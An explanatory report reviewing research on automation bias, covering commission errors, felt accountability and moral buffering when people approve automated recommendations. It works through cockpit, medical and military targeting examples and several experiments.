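# Commission errors, felt accountability and moral buffering in approving automated recommendations

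## What do commission error, felt accountability and moral buffer mean?

People who must approve a computer's recommendations sometimes approve a wrong one even though evidence against it is available. Psychologists began studying this error in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. It now concerns anyone who approves a machine's output, including military officers who approve strikes.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka described a scenario she gave to students. A pilot is flying a twin-engine airliner when there is a loud bang. The aircraft becomes hard to handle and the pilot smells smoke. A message that engine 1 is on fire and should be turned off flashes on the screen of the flight management system, the on-board computer that monitors the engines, fuel and electrics. But the engine gauges show engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Turning off a burning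 engine is important, but turning off the healthy one could leave the aircraft unable to reach an airport. Skitka modelled the scenario on an incident that Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues had used in a full flight simulation in 1992.

The flight management system is a decision aid, a system that alerts a person or recommends an action but leaves the person to act. The pilot is the approver, because the recommendation has no effect on the engine until he or she accepts it.

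The message on the screen combines an alert with a recommendation. "Engine 1 is on fire" is an alert, a claim about the state of the aircraft. "Turn engine 1 off" is a recommendation, and it can be wrong even when the alert is right. If engine 1 is burning but engine 2 has already died, turning engine 1 off leaves the aircraft with no power. After a bare alert, the pilot still has to think about the engines to work out what to do, whereas a recommendation requires only approval. Military software can produce both. A symbol that marks an approaching aircraft as hostile is an alert, and a prompt to fire at it is a recommendation.

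### What counts as a commission error

Skitka defines a commission error as following an automated directive or warning without verifying it against other available information, or in spite of other information that contradicts it. The definition covers alerts as well as recommendations. It applies both to a pilot who shuts down an engine on an automated recommendation without checking the gauges and to one who does so after reading gauges that contradict the recommendation.

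An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to notice that the aircraft is drifting off its altitude. No warning sounds, but the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan. Approval steps mostly invite commission errors, because the approver starts work after the machine has proposed something. An officer who looks only at what the software has marked can also make omission errors, for instance by missing an unmarked school next to the target.

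Both errors fall under automation bias, which means using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, a 1998 study of airline cockpits, called it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. The shortcut skips the cross-check, a look at independent information, such as the cockpit gauges, that could show the recommendation to be wrong. This is often sensible, because decision aids are usually right and a pilot who investigated every message would have little time left to fly. But a pilot in the habit of skipping the cross-check will also tend to skip it when the aid is wrong.

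Siding with the computer against an instrument can even be the better bet. In her scenario Skitka told the students how often each source was correct, for example the computer 50% of the time and the gauges 80%. Suppose that exactly one engine is at fault, that either was equally likely to fail, and that the two sources err independently. If the computer is right with probability *p* and the gauges with probability *q*, then once they disagree the probability that the computer is right is

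*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)].

With Skitka's figures of 50% accuracy for the computer and 80% for the gauges, the probability that the computer is right when the two disagree is 20%, so the pilot should believe the gauges. If the computer is right 90% of the time and the gauges are unchanged, the probability is about 69%. A pilot who then trusts the computer and shuts down the wrong engine has made an error, but it would be unfair to call the decision biased. If the gauges are never wrong, the probability is zero. This was the case in Skitka's flight-simulation tasks, where participants knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the automated aid was not, so they had no good reason to follow a prompt that the gauges contradicted.

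Following a wrong recommendation that nobody could have checked is a different failure. Suppose one broken sensor feeds both the computer and the gauges, so that every display in the cockpit wrongly points to engine 1. A pilot who shuts that engine down has acted on the available evidence, and the fault lies with the equipment or its designers. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore count the act as automation bias only when contrary evidence is accessible. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University policy brief by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), defines a commission error more loosely, as following incorrect directions from the automation. The stricter definition is more useful because an approver, however careful, cannot prevent an error when there is nothing to check.

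Jovchevski and colleagues count contradictory information as "accessible" only if someone with the expertise the job calls for could recognise it as contradictory, given "optimal cognitive effort". Information in the system that would take unreasonable time or work to reach does not qualify. They apply this test to Lavender, software that the Israel Defense Forces used during the Gaza war to produce lists of potential targets. Human analysts frequently approved its targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes in a few seconds each, and some writers have called this automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the resulting deaths are not due to automation bias to the extent that the analysts cannot reasonably have had time to verify anything. They call these deaths examples of wrongful use, or malicious misuse, of the system.

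That moves much of the blame from the analyst to whoever set the pace, which seems right, but the blame is hard to divide in practice. If an approver needs a minute, has thirty seconds and uses only five, both the approver and the people who set the limit are partly at fault.

### Accountability, liability and responsibility

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean a type of expectation. According to Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) in *An accountability account*, a review of research on accountability at work, a person with this expectation believes that some audience may evaluate their decision and may ask for an explanation, and that rewards or penalties depend on the result. The person can believe this even if no evaluation ever takes place. Elsewhere, "accountability" often refers to something outside the person. In *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, for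 instance, accountability frameworks are the organised, rule-governed practices by which institutions reward or punish behaviour.

Imposed accountability means that people are told they will have to justify their decisions to someone. Felt accountability is a person's own sense of being answerable for a decision. Telling people that they are accountable does not guarantee that they feel accountable. Hall and colleagues describe accountability as a state of mind rather than a state of affairs, and note that people under the same formal demands perceive them differently. One officer may sign a form that makes him answerable for every approval and never think of it again, while another worries about each decision although nobody has asked her to explain one.

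What a person expects to have to explain also matters. Process accountability means having to justify how one reached a decision, rather than how it turned out. An airline holds its captain accountable for the process if it asks which instruments she read before shutting down the engine. If it asks only whether the aircraft landed safely, she can meet that standard by guessing correctly.

Feeling accountable can lead a person to accept a recommendation instead of checking it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of physicians who use NarxCare, a system that guides drug prescribing. Those who depart from its recommendations risk being labelled "overprescribers", damaging their reputation and possibly losing their licence. Such a physician may follow the system precisely because they feel accountable. An approver whose superiors want quick approvals could be in the same position.

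Legal liability is exposure to damages or punishment under the law, and it does not depend on whether anyone expects to be questioned later. An airline may owe compensation for a crash in which the pilot read every gauge correctly. A company can also own a computer system without having to answer for the harm the system causes. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "ownership without liability", one of four barriers to accountability that she described in 1996 and that Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisited.

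Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives three conditions that most accounts share: the person's action helped to cause the outcome, the person was able to know and consider the possible consequences, and the person was free to act otherwise. The pilot with working gauges meets all three. Without the gauges, the pilot could not have known that engine 1 was healthy and so would not be to blame. For the same reason, the shutdown would not be a commission error. The psychologists' definition and the philosophers' conditions therefore lead to largely the same judgment about who is at fault.

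Responsibility in this sense needs no audience. A pilot is to blame for a mistake even if nobody ever discovers it. Hall and colleagues report that several researchers distinguish accountability from responsibility because accountability requires an external audience. They also allow that people may act as their own audience, so felt accountability can overlap with conscience.

### What a moral buffer is

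A moral buffer, a term from the engineer Mary Cummings, is an interface or automated recommendation that lets people distance themselves morally from their actions. It is a feature of the equipment or procedure. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) writes that it may enable what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement, in which people suspend their self-censure and can then do reprehensible things.

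A moral buffer is similar to the "computer as scapegoat", one of the barriers on Nissenbaum's list, which Cooper and colleagues explain as shifting blame to computer systems as if they were moral actors. People can do that long after the harm, such as at an inquiry, even if they felt no less responsible when they acted. A moral buffer, by contrast, matters during the decision, because it changes what the approver feels while they can still refuse.

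Cummings discusses accountability, responsibility and moral agency almost as one idea, which makes her argument harder to test. A volunteer who expects to explain his choices to an experimenter has an outside audience in mind, while an officer who no longer feels that a death is her doing has lost something closer to conscience. Evidence about accountability to others therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a person's own sense of responsibility, or the reverse.

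### From the engine to the target

In a military example, software searches images and intercepted signals and nominates a building as a target, and an officer must accept or reject the nomination. The officer can check it against live video, intelligence reports and a list of protected sites, just as the pilot could check the gauges. If these sources show that the building is a clinic and the officer approves the strike anyway, the decision has the same form as the pilot's. In both cases, a decision aid recommended a wrong and irreversible action, and a person with the power to refuse approved it although contrary evidence was available.

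The comparison is limited because a pilot is on board and shares the passengers' fate, while Cummings was thinking of weapons fired from more than 1,000 miles away, including missiles that a commander can redirect in flight to a new target within minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who acts at such a distance may not know the people affected or experience much of what happens to them, and so may feel less responsible.

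Checking may also be harder for an officer than for a pilot. Engine gauges are a few inches from the pilot's hand, and in the scenario they are a separate source of information. The video an officer uses to check a target may be the same video the software analysed. If it shows the wrong building, it can mislead the software, the officer and a second officer who reviews the first one's work. This is a common-cause error, in which one fault misleads several reviewers at once, so their checks are not independent. Adding a second reviewer may also lead to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task than on the same task alone.

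The first claim to test is that people who feel accountable for a decision check the machine's recommendation more carefully and so make fewer commission errors. The second is that interfaces and automated recommendations weaken that feeling. If both are true, a screen designed to keep a human in charge of a weapon could make wrongful strikes more likely by making approval feel like less of a decision. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. An officer may feel fully accountable for a strike but have no time to look at the video, or feel little accountability but check everything out of habit.

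Different researchers made the two claims, about a decade apart. The first came from a collaboration between Skitka's group at the University of Illinois at Chicago and Mosier at NASA Ames, a government research centre in California. By August 1996 they were presenting experiments on accountability as a remedy for automation bias. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested it on two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. Further studies, with students and with professional pilots, followed until 2000. Cummings published the second claim while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (Cummings, 2004) and then in the 2006 article, which extended it to medicine. In that article she argues from other people's research, including the Illinois and NASA experiments, and reports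 no experiment of her own.

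## What did pilots and students do when automation gave a wrong prompt?

The engine scenario that Skitka gave to students began as an emergency in a flight simulator. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared how crews handled it with different checklists, which list the steps for a procedure or a fault. Some crews had the traditional paper checklist and others had one of two electronic versions. One version required the crew to acknowledge each item after completing it, while the other detected completed items by itself and needed no acknowledgement (Degani and Palmer, 1991, *Electronic checklists*).

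As in Skitka's version, the electronic checklist pointed to the healthier engine as the one to shut down. Aviation Today, a trade publication, later reported that 75% of the crews with the automatic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of the crews with the paper checklist.

Those percentages probably describe very few crews. Degani and Palmer tested twelve crews from one airline, and the 1992 paper has the same authors and the same three kinds of checklist as that experiment, so both papers probably describe the same flights. If the researchers divided the crews evenly, each group had four crews, and the comparison is between three errors and one. If the checklists made no difference and four of these eight crews were going to make the error anyway, three or more of those four would be in the automatic group about 24% of the time by chance. The result is a reason to worry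 about automatic checklists, but it is weak evidence of how much harm they do.

Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who worked from a checklist with crews who carried out the steps from memory. They concluded that memorised steps discourage crews from gathering information, as do checklists that encourage crews to rely on the checklist's description of the aircraft's state. A well-practised routine, like automation, can therefore lead crews to skip checking the gauges.

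### A fire that did not exist

The 1998 study of airline cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, which also tested whether accountability reduces errors, used a simpler simulator. Pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them beforehand that five indicators besides the alerting system's message could reveal an engine fire. They programmed the system to display a false fire message while the other indicators showed no sign of fire.

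Every pilot shut down the engine, although Aviation Today reported that "virtually all" of them did. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Shutting down an engine can be the better choice even when a fire is unlikely, because ignoring a real fire can destroy an aircraft, whereas an airliner can usually land safely after losing a healthy engine. If ignoring a real fire were 20 times as harmful as shutting down a healthy engine, it would be worth shutting down whenever the chance of a fire exceeded 1 in 21, or about 5%. But five indicators with no sign of fire should have made a fire very unlikely. The pilots also broke a rule they endorsed, since their own answers show that they did not think the message justified a shutdown.

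Many of the pilots did not realise that they had broken it. When they explained their decisions, 67% remembered supporting signs of fire that never appeared. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this phantom memory. She writes that it also occurred in a 2001 study, and that pilots in both studies used the imagined signs to justify the shutdown. She attributes this to experience, which can lead pilots to see what they expect to see. That is plausible, but confirming it would take a comparison with novices.

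The false memories could have formed when a pilot glanced at the panel and misread it, or later, when a pilot who had never looked filled the gap with what a fire normally looks like. Only the first pilot would have attempted a cross-check, but both would sincerely give the same account. This is a problem for any procedure that relies on asking approvers what they checked. A record of which displays they opened or where they looked would be better evidence.

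The experiment had only one false fire message, so the 100% rate may not hold for other wrong prompts. Pilots train to respond quickly to engine fires, which may have made this message unusually persuasive. They might have been slower to act on a false message about a fuel pump, for example. Measuring how often people follow wrong prompts requires many prompts.

### Eighty students and a hundred events

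*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment with more prompts. Skitka's report to NASA describes it in more detail. Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit. They worked on W/PANES (Workload/PerformANcE Simulation), which NASA Ames had developed to reproduce the monitoring and tracking work of a commercial flight on an ordinary computer screen divided into four parts.

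In one part, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving circle. This tracking was continuous and took most of the student's attention. The second part was a map on which the aircraft passed red and blue waypoints, and the student had to press a matching button at each one. The third part had four gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, the student had to press the button for that gauge, or a reset button if three gauges entered their red zones together. If the student did nothing, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

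The fourth part showed messages from a decision aid, the Automated Monitoring Aid. Half of the students had this aid, which alerted them to events and recommended what to press, while the other half had to notice events themselves. Each student flew eight flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds, with 100 events in total, an average of one every 40 seconds.

The aid worked properly on 88 of the 100 events. On six others, it displayed nothing when the student needed to respond, which allowed omission errors. On the remaining six, its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map, which allowed commission errors. The student could check a recommendation just by looking at another part of the same 14-inch screen.

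Afterwards, all the students with the aid correctly remembered the experimenters telling them that the instruments were always accurate. They also thought the aid's recommendations were right about 82% of the time, when they were actually right 94% of the time. Forgetting the instructions or overestimating the aid therefore cannot explain most of the errors.

On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, or 65%. Skitka gives the distribution as percentages of 39 students, which convert to the following whole numbers of students.

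| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 | Students | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 7 | 17.9% |
| 3 | 6 | 15.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 9 | 23.1% |
| 6 | 9 | 23.1% |

Of the 39 students in this experiment, 38 followed at least one wrong recommendation, but only 18 followed five or six, and another 16 rejected at least half. These results don't support the common paraphrase that nearly all the students almost always obeyed the computer. Most students, 29 of the 39, followed some wrong recommendations and rejected others. Sorting people into those who check and those who obey would therefore miss much of the problem, since the same person often did both within an hour or so.

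### Did the aid help or harm?

Overall, the students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without it.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Displayed nothing | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.08 | 6.01 |
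| Total | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka reports the totals and the scores on the 88 ordinary events directly. The scores in the second row come from the average number of events that students missed, which was 2.44 with the aid and 0.18 without it. In the third row, 2.08 is six minus the 3.92 commission errors. The 6.01 is the unaided students' total minus their other scores, and it differs from six only because of rounding.

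The aid added about 11.2 correct responses on the ordinary events. It reduced correct responses by about 2.3 where it displayed nothing and 3.9 where it gave a wrong prompt, for a net gain of 5. Skitka and colleagues write in the journal article's abstract that the unaided students outperformed those with the aid. This is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of all 100 events together.

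Whether a net gain of 5 is worth having depends on how serious the errors are. The total counts every error equally, so pressing a button for a healthy gauge counts the same as overlooking a waypoint. The aid's gain on the ordinary events, minus its loss on the silent ones, is about 8.9 correct responses. Dividing this by the 3.9 commission errors gives about 2.3, so if a commission error is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as any other error, the students were better off without the aid. In a cockpit, shutting down the only working engine is far worse than reporting a waypoint late, so an aid with the same error pattern could do more harm than good while improving the overall score.

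This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if the stakes were higher, and they might not. The students lost nothing when they pressed a wrong button, and anyone who followed every recommendation without looking would have been right about 94% of the time, so some may reasonably have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. They had also practised for only ten minutes. The 1998 pilots are useful evidence because they had professional training and still followed a false message, although they too knew that no real aircraft was at risk.

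The NASA report is inconsistent about how accurate the aided students were on the silent events. Skitka's discussion says 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses in six chances means about 59%. The lower figure is almost certainly right. The aided students' scores add up to exactly 88.67 only if the average number of misses was 2.44, and Aviation Today's summary of the journal article gives a miss rate of 41%, which also matches the lower figure. The students followed 65% of the wrong recommendations, so the two figures probably got mixed up.

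Students without the aid are a good comparison group for the silent events. They missed only 3% of them, so the aid made students much less watchful. They can't serve as an equivalent comparison for the six events with wrong recommendations. They got full marks on those because they received no wrong prompts, and Skitka treats commission errors as logically impossible without an aid.

The 65% therefore measures how often students followed wrong advice from a computer, but not how much its coming from a computer affected them. They might have followed a fellow student's wrong advice just as often. An experiment could test this by giving a second group the same six wrong recommendations from a person, with the same warning that the source was fallible. If both groups followed them equally often, the problem would be deference to advice in general rather than to automation specifically.

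### Wrong advice about ice

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, studied pilots and did include a comparison group for wrong advice. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but they call for nearly opposite recoveries, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated landing approaches with icing. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display showing the aircraft's condition, and nine had a command display showing what to do about it.

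The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the type of icing was familiar, when the icing began, and whether the autopilot was in use. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid. Inaccurate information hurt performance particularly with the command display and in unfamiliar icing.

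The harm from wrong advice is clear here because pilots with no aid faced the same hazard. The difference between the two displays also supports distinguishing alerts from recommendations. Pilots shown a wrong status had to work out their own response, and in doing so may have noticed that the aircraft wasn't behaving as the display suggested. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

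Some of these pilots' mistakes may not have been commission errors in the strict sense, which requires accessible contrary evidence. Icing is harder to interpret than a gauge in its red zone, especially for a pilot who has never encountered that kind of ice. Some pilots may have looked for contrary evidence and been unable to make sense of it. With nine pilots in each group, the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much worse command displays are.

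Pilots do sometimes notice when their sources conflict. In a 2007 experiment that Mosier summarises, she and four colleagues asked pilots to diagnose problems when some of the information was contradictory. When they found conflicts, the pilots took longer, consulted more information and double-checked more often. But when they had to decide quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. They may have behaved so differently from the pilots in the 1998 study partly because their task was to find out what was wrong, whereas the 1998 pilots received a message that appeared to have settled the question. The two experiments also differed in other ways.

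### When experts had already been right

It is often hard to tell whether a person who follows wrong advice would have got the answer right alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by recording each person's judgement before they saw the advice. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later they judged the images again with predictions from an AI system. In each round they assessed half of the images under time pressure.

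The researchers counted a case as automation bias only if an expert's first judgement was correct and wrong advice from the AI then overturned it. This is a stricter test than in the student experiment, where following a wrong recommendation was enough. A correct first judgement is also evidence that the expert could read the image and so had access to the information needed to reject the advice. By this measure, the rate of automation bias was about 7%. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

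The pathologists' 7% and the students' 65% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that pathologists are about nine times as careful. The 65% is a share of wrong recommendations only, whereas a rate of overturned judgements can be low simply because the AI is usually right and gives few chances to be misled. For example, suppose that in 20 of 100 judgements the expert is right at first and the AI is wrong. If the expert gives way in seven of those 20, the rate is 7% of all judgements but 35% of the cases in which this error was possible.

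The strict measure can also count too many errors. An expert who estimates the same image twice may give different numbers, so some correct first estimates would have become wrong two weeks later even without the AI. A control group that repeated the task without advice would show how many. The measure also misses some errors because it leaves out experts who were unsure or slightly wrong at first and whom the AI made more wrong.

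The AI improved the experts' performance overall, much as the aid had improved the students' total score. But Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, who found that erroneous decision support made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

Unlike the students pressing buttons, the pathologists could also give the advice partial weight. If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI predicts 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the two estimates have had equal influence. Rosbach and colleagues found in their statistical model that the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's first estimate did. They treat this as a sign of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen. But they note that giving independent advice about half the weight is generally rational, so this influence isn't a bias in itself. It becomes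 a problem when experts give wrong predictions the same weight as right ones.

Time pressure increased the AI's influence on the experts' estimates but did not make them abandon correct judgements more often. When wrong advice misled them, their answers were further from the truth under time pressure than without it. Experts relied on the AI less if they had more professional experience or had been more confident in their unaided judgements, and more if they felt more confident while using it.

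## Why do people follow a prompt that their own instruments contradict?

A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine on a computer's advice may never have looked at the engine gauges, may have looked without taking in what they showed, or may have read them correctly but trusted the computer more. All three are commission errors, and no one can tell from the shutdown alone which one happened. But they call for different remedies. More prominent gauges would help a pilot who doesn't look at them, but not one who reads them correctly and still trusts the computer more.

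The experiment in which students followed 65% of the wrong recommendations recorded which buttons they pressed but not where they looked. Skitka therefore ran three more studies in which participants did not have to search for information.

### When both sources are in plain view

Skitka gave students a written description of an emergency, told them what the computer and the gauges indicated, and stated how often each was right. She reasoned that if students still favoured the computer, they must be discounting the gauges, and that if the preference vanished, the earlier errors had probably come from a failure to check the gauges.

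Seventy students judged the engine fire, 69 judged a car with a possible oil problem, and 61 judged a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. In the engine scenario, each student made 18 choices, one for each combination of computer accuracy (50%, 80% or 90%), gauge accuracy (the same three levels), and a near or distant airport. Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges, so a student with no preference would average zero.

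The group averages were 0.01 for the engine, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor, so the students as a group did not favour the computer. In the engine scenario, when the sources differed in accuracy, the great majority followed the more accurate one, however far away the airport was.

An average of zero could result from some people favouring computers and others favouring gauges. In the engine scenario, individual averages clustered around +0.33 and −0.33, and Skitka concluded that some people systematically prefer one source. But the preference may have been so mild that it never led them to choose the less accurate source. In 6 of the 18 choices, the two sources were equally accurate. A student who followed the more accurate source in the other 12 and always broke ties in favour of the computer would average 6/18, or 0.33. One who always broke ties in favour of the gauges would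 average −0.33.

The scenarios make it unlikely that the students in the flight simulation were mainly discounting the gauges. They are weaker evidence that those students failed to look, because Skitka inferred this by ruling out the alternative. A student who glances at a gauge without absorbing the reading would also do better when an experimenter states it. The scenarios also removed the joystick task and gave students exact percentages, which made the choice much easier than in a cockpit.

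A 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, provides more direct evidence. In it, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. Wrong advice from the system increased commission errors by 65.8% in simple cases, compared with no advice. The researchers attributed this partly to students looking up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

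### A preference for acting

In the flight simulation, the aid always told students to press something, while the gauges often indicated that no action was needed. Some students may have followed the aid because they preferred acting to waiting, rather than because they trusted a computer. Skitka tested this explanation in the car and reactor scenarios by varying which source called for action.

In the car scenario, students imagined driving home late in the evening. Half read that the computer advised stopping at once because the engine had no oil pressure, while the gauges looked normal. The other half read that the gauges showed the problem and the computer found nothing wrong. In eight of the nine combinations of computer and gauge accuracy, students tended to side with whichever source implied that they should stop. The exception was when the computer was right 50% of the time and the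 gauges were right 90% of the time. In that case, students followed the gauges whether or not they showed a problem. The preference for stopping also disappeared when the car was in a dangerous neighbourhood.

In the reactor scenario, an emergency shutdown could cut off electricity to thousands of residents for hours. Students shut the reactor down about two-thirds of the time, whether the computer or the gauges indicated that they should. They followed the computer in about 68% of their choices when it recommended a shutdown (average score 0.36), and the gauges in about 69% when those indicated one (average score −0.38). The tendency to shut it down was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity.

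Some of this behavior, which Skitka calls an action bias, looks like sensible caution. Suppose a computer with 80% accuracy indicates overheating, while gauges with 90% accuracy indicate that all is well. If both conditions were equally likely beforehand and the two sources err independently, the chance that the reactor is overheating is about 31%. It is reasonable to accept a few hours without electricity to avoid that risk. The chance would be much lower in a real plant, where overheating is rare, but the students in Skitka's study had no figures for how often it happens.

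In both scenarios, acting was also the safer option for the engine or the reactor, so the results can't show whether the students preferred action or caution. For an officer who approves strikes, a preference for action would favour approval, but a preference for caution could lead to approving or refusing, depending on whether the officer is more afraid of letting an attacker through or of killing civilians.

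### Opening a reading without taking it in

Researchers in Berlin recorded which readings people checked before accepting an automated diagnosis. They used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. When something breaks, a decision aid identifies the fault and the participant sends a repair order. The readings that could confirm or refute the diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on them. Each click reveals one reading for ten seconds, and the computer logs it. Most faults take two to four readings to verify, though the hardest also require the participant to test the system's response.

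In two studies that Bahner, Manzey and others published in 2008, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed, which fits Skitka's explanation.

In the first experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students trained for several hours and passed a test on the system. The researchers warned the 42 who would have the aid that it could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students accepted. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without the aid got it right.

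| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students who received the wrong diagnosis | 42 | 88 |
| Students who accepted it | 18 | 11 |
| Accepted it without opening every reading they needed | 7 | 6 |
| Accepted it after opening every reading they needed | 11 | 5 |

Reading times in the first experiment suggest that many of the 11 students who opened everything but accepted the wrong diagnosis never noticed the conflict, though some may have noticed it and trusted the aid anyway. A person weighing two conflicting sources would probably slow down. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, but those who accepted it spent no longer than usual.

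In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Of the five who had opened everything and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, four could not report the readings correctly. Three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow was much lower. This resembles the phantom memory of the airline pilots, except that these students had opened the real reading, as recorded in the log. The fifth student remembered all the contrary evidence but could not clearly explain his decision. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

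Some people open the readings that contradict a prompt but don't take in what they show, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Their direct evidence for this comes from only four people, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. They also recorded clicks, not eye movements, so a student who had clicked through the same readings all afternoon could have opened one out of habit and looked elsewhere. Either way, an organisation that audits its approvers may find a complete cross-check in the log even though the person learned nothing from it.

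### Seeing the evidence and overriding it

Jovchevski and colleagues compare two explanations of automation bias. The first, from Mosier and Skitka, is that people follow a machine to save mental effort. The second is that people trust machines more than the machines' performance warrants. A wish to save effort explains why someone would skip the gauges. It explains less well why someone would read the gauges and then ignore them, because that person has already made the effort. Excessive trust could explain why they ignore what they read.

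They therefore distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which they regard as negligence, people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence available to them. In the strong form, people know about the evidence but defer to the machine, treating its judgement as more credible than their own simply because it comes from the machine.

Some of the Berlin students don't fit either category. They did more than the weak form implies, because they tried to verify the diagnosis, but they didn't knowingly override the contrary evidence, because they were unaware of it. Their fault, if any, seems closer to negligence, since they had the right readings open and did not pay attention to them.

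Jovchevski and colleagues' evidence for the strong form comes from the pathologists who estimated tumour cells before and after seeing an AI's predictions. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the pathologist gave up their own judgement for the AI's. The change improved accuracy in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38. This shows that experts sometimes give up correct answers, but not that they trusted the AI too much overall, because a split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance if switching was as likely to help as to harm.

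They also cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues. Participants examined another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate, and some then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Among participants who thought the other player was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of those without advice chose to cooperate, compared with 44% of those who received AI-labelled advice encouraging cooperation. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. The student experiment at Illinois left open whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general, but in this experiment the label made a difference.

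However, predicting what a stranger will do is largely guesswork, and people may give up a guess more easily than a gauge reading they know is accurate. Participants also had to estimate how good the AI was, whereas Skitka told her students how accurate each source was. That may be why discounting appeared in the game and not in her scenarios.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deferring to an AI can be biased however unsure someone is of their own judgement. They answer the objection that such uncertainty can make deferring rational with an example of a biased decision. A loan officer thinks that an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contained too few people with irregular incomes, but follows its rating because the system has usually been right.

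The example is convincing because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the system. It doesn't show that an unsure person without such a reason is biased, because siding with the more accurate source can be the better choice. The same is true for the pilot with a computer and gauges.

### When is a check worth the effort?

The psychologist Neville Moray made a similar objection to the research on people who don't check. Someone who checks a very reliable aid only occasionally will miss some of its errors, even if checking more often would be a waste of time. So a missed error doesn't prove that the person checked too little. To show that, researchers must first establish how much checking would have been right.

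Suppose that a recommendation is right with probability *r*, that checking it costs *c*, and that following a wrong one causes a loss of *L*. If a check always reveals an error, it is worth making when

(1 − *r*)*L* > *c*.

The aid in the student experiment gave correct recommendations 94% of the time. At *r* = 0.94, a check is worthwhile if *L* is more than about 17 times *c*. A ten-second check is therefore worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation would do more harm than losing about 170 seconds of the person's time. A wrong recommendation about a routine waypoint might not do that much harm.

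Checking an engine before shutting it down is clearly worthwhile. Even if the warning system were right 99.9% of the time, a ten-second check would be justified if shutting down the wrong engine were worse than losing about three hours of a pilot's time. The main complication is that *c* includes any harm from the delay, since a real fire would burn for ten more seconds during the check.

Moray's objection is a better defence of the students, who had nothing to lose by pressing the wrong button. But they believed the aid was 82% accurate, and at that accuracy a check is worthwhile once the loss from an error (*L*) reaches only about 5.5 times the burden of checking (*c*).

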